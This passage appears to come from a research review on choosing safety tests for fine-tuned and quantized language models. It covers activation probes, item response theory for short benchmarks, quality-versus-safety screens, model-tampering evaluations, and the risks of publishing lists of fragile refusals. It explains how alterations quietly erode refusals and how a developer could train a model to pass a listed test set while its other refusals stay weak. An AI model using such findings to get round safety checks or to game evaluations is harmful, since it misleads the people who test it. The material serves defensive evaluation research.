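The researchers wanted to know whether these models could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or could still do so but refused less often. They trained a probe (a linear classifier) on each original model's activations to separate the two kinds of request, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply, which is part of the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn.

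At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, with an AUC of at least 0.9987. Just before the reply, the gap between the two kinds of request, measured in standard deviations, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened and 87% in the others. The activations still contained the information about harm, but less of it appeared where the model begins its answer.

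A probe detects information but can't show whether the model uses it. The result at the end of the request was also less clear on requests from other sources, where the gap shrank to a median of 84% in the models with weakened refusals.

The most important result for choosing tests is that the original model's probe scores just before the reply poorly predicted which individual requests a fine-tuned model would comply with (AUCs of 0.45 to 0.68 across models). The same probe had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.96 when applied to the fine-tuned model's activations. Most of the requests the fine-tuned models complied with had therefore not looked borderline in the original model.

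Three requests to Llama-3.1-8B illustrate this. They were scored on a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1. After fine-tuning, a request about collecting email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. A request about growing resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still refused. A request about stealing personal information stayed near 0.97, and the model still refused.

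This leaves more room for training history to help with fine-tuning than with compression. One of the eight models was OLMo-2-13B, whose family has public checkpoints, so researchers could test whether learning speed predicts which of its refusals fail. They would have to compare it with a method that takes little compute: running each request through the fine-tuned model once and ranking the requests by the probe's score, without generating or judging replies. Training history would have the advantage of being available before the fine-tuning.

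A ranking learned from one fine-tuning run may also fail on the next. Three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26.

Another approach is to learn from the first few tests of the altered model. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) did this for systems that repair software. Its method groups similar tests on which the original system performed consistently, runs a few from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how much the system's behaviour has changed. The method was faster than a random order at finding the groups where performance had got worse, on every dataset and with every budget tested. A safety tester could similarly try a few prompts from each category of harm before deciding where to use the remaining tests. *CASPER* compared its method only with random order,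 so the result doesn't show whether it would beat a ranking by uncertainty.

### Short tests that compare models

Item response theory, a method from exam design, can reduce a large safety benchmark to a few prompts. It treats each model as a student and each prompt as an exam question, or item. A model has an ability θ, and an item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. The probability of a safe answer is

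P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ again converts any number to a probability. An item is most informative about a model when a²P(1−P) is large. An adaptive test gives the most informative item, updates its estimate of the model's ability from the answer, and repeats.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, using 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. This advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

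In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked whether a short test would rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. On one benchmark, 6 adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. On HarmBench, randomly chosen items did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items reached a correlation of 0.9, while the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000 items.

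Both studies chose items that are good for comparing models, but such items may still rarely flip within one model. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's ability from 2 to 1.5. An item with a discrimination of 3 and a difficulty of 0 separates average models sharply, but this model's chance of a safe answer on it falls only from 99.8% to 98.9%. On an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2, the chance falls from 50% to 38%.

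An adaptive test would choose the second item for this model, so it could detect the drop in ability. It could still miss flips that cancel out, as Mistral-7B's nearly did with a 3-bit cache, because the ability estimate would hardly change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item ability test could not distinguish, even though the paired models differed on a median of 1,052 items.

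Treating altered copies of a single model as the students might be more useful for flips. The fitted difficulties and discriminations would then describe how each prompt responds as that model changes. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that these values depend on the group of models tested, which is a good reason to fit them to the kind of change the tester cares about. Researchers could then check whether training measures predict the fitted values.

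Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared answers to check which model an online service was running. They collected answers to 500 chosen items from 16 services, matched them to saved answers, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. This item-by-item comparison is close to a flip record, and the researchers allowed for services not always repeating their own answers.

### Deciding which altered models to test

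Before choosing prompts, a developer has to decide whether an altered model needs safety tests. One shortcut is to check the model's general quality first and test its safety only if quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights.

In nine of the combinations, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points as its refusal rate fell by 68. Kadadekar also compared each quality measure with each safety measure within each model. In all 36 pairings, the two moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no single correction would make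 quality a reliable guide to safety.

Kaya found much the same with a different measure of quality, the loss on harmless replies. The 4-bit format MXFP4 raised this loss more than any other format in every model, but it didn't make Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply. The standard 4-bit format did make that more likely, even though it raised the loss less.

Kadadekar built a screen to decide which compressed copies of a model need full safety tests. It measures how much the wording of the model's refusals has changed, including their length and whether most still begin the same way. The screen selected 22 of 45 copies for testing, including all nine dangerous ones and one borderline one. Recalculating the screen's weights without the copy being scored gave the same result.

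Ten cases are too few to show that such a screen is reliable, and the 95% Wilson interval for the share it catches goes as low as 72%. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoff using the same 45 copies, so other developers would need to recalibrate them. The screen also needs some refusals from the altered model, so the tester still has to run some harmful requests.

Testers can also test a model by altering it. They usually look for prompts that produce bad behaviour, but they can't try every prompt, so they may miss the worst behaviour. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that developers had trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They used the results of a few tests to predict how much of that knowledge the most effective prompt-based test would recover. With four tests,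 the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 (about 59% of the variation explained) when all four were prompt-based, and 0.83 (about 69%) when some could modify the model's weights or activations.

Tests that changed the weights also gave cautious estimates. The stronger of two such tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based test in 64 of the 65 versions. All the versions come from one model, and many are checkpoints from the same unlearning run, so the correlations may not hold elsewhere. The correlations are also across model versions rather than across prompts. Researchers could check whether the refusals that flip under a light intervention are the ones that fail when testers reword the prompts.

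### Private records, new prompts and unfamiliar failures

Usually only the developer has the full training record, so outside testers can't calculate most training measures. The developer could share the scores without sharing the data behind them. Outsiders couldn't check how the scores were calculated, but they could test the ranking on a random sample of low-scoring prompts. Many flips in that sample would suggest that the ranking is misleading. If the weights are public, outsiders can use margins and activations instead of training measures.

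New prompts have no training history, but a developer who kept the checkpoints can calculate learning speed for them. Most pretraining checkpoints will probably help little with refusals, because developers generally teach models to refuse in later stages. The developer would therefore also need to save checkpoints from those stages. Using the history of a similar training example instead is easier but riskier, since Baluta and colleagues found that unlearning affected similar sentence pairs differently depending on whether they had been in the training data.

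A predictor built from past flips may also miss new kinds of failure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) found a related trade-off in five systems, where a search for varied failures covered more types than an ordinary guided search but found fewer failures overall. A tester who counts only the flips found would therefore prefer the ordinary search, which is more likely to miss new kinds of failure.

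The best protection is to reserve a large enough part of the budget for random tests among the low-scoring prompts. In the example, 120 of the 9,000 low-scoring prompts flip. A random sample of 100 has a 26% chance of containing none of them, and a clean result would still be compatible with about 270 flips in that group. A sample of 300 reduces that chance to about 2%, but the tester then finds about 60 flips in total instead of 80.

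Even 300 random tests can miss a rare category. If only ten of the 9,000 prompts concern a particular danger, the sample has about a 29% chance of including at least one of them. Taking a few prompts from every category prevents this for dangers the tester has thought of. Finding failures that no prompt in the pool would trigger requires new prompts.

Publishing a list of fragile refusals could help someone get harmful answers from a compressed or fine-tuned copy of the model. Developers can publish their methods and overall flip rates, and share the prompts only with independent testers. Cao and colleagues released their probes, scores and labels but not the models' answers to harmful requests. Kadadekar also prioritized scored results over a ready-made set of harmful requests.

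Keeping the list private makes the results harder for others to check. Publishing it may carry limited risk when flips depend on one particular format, as some did in Kaya's tests, but a refusal with a very small margin could fail under many different changes. A list can also mislead its owner, because a developer could train the model to refuse every listed prompt while its refusals of similar requests stayed just as fragile. Writing some new prompts for each release and drawing a new random sample would help expose this.
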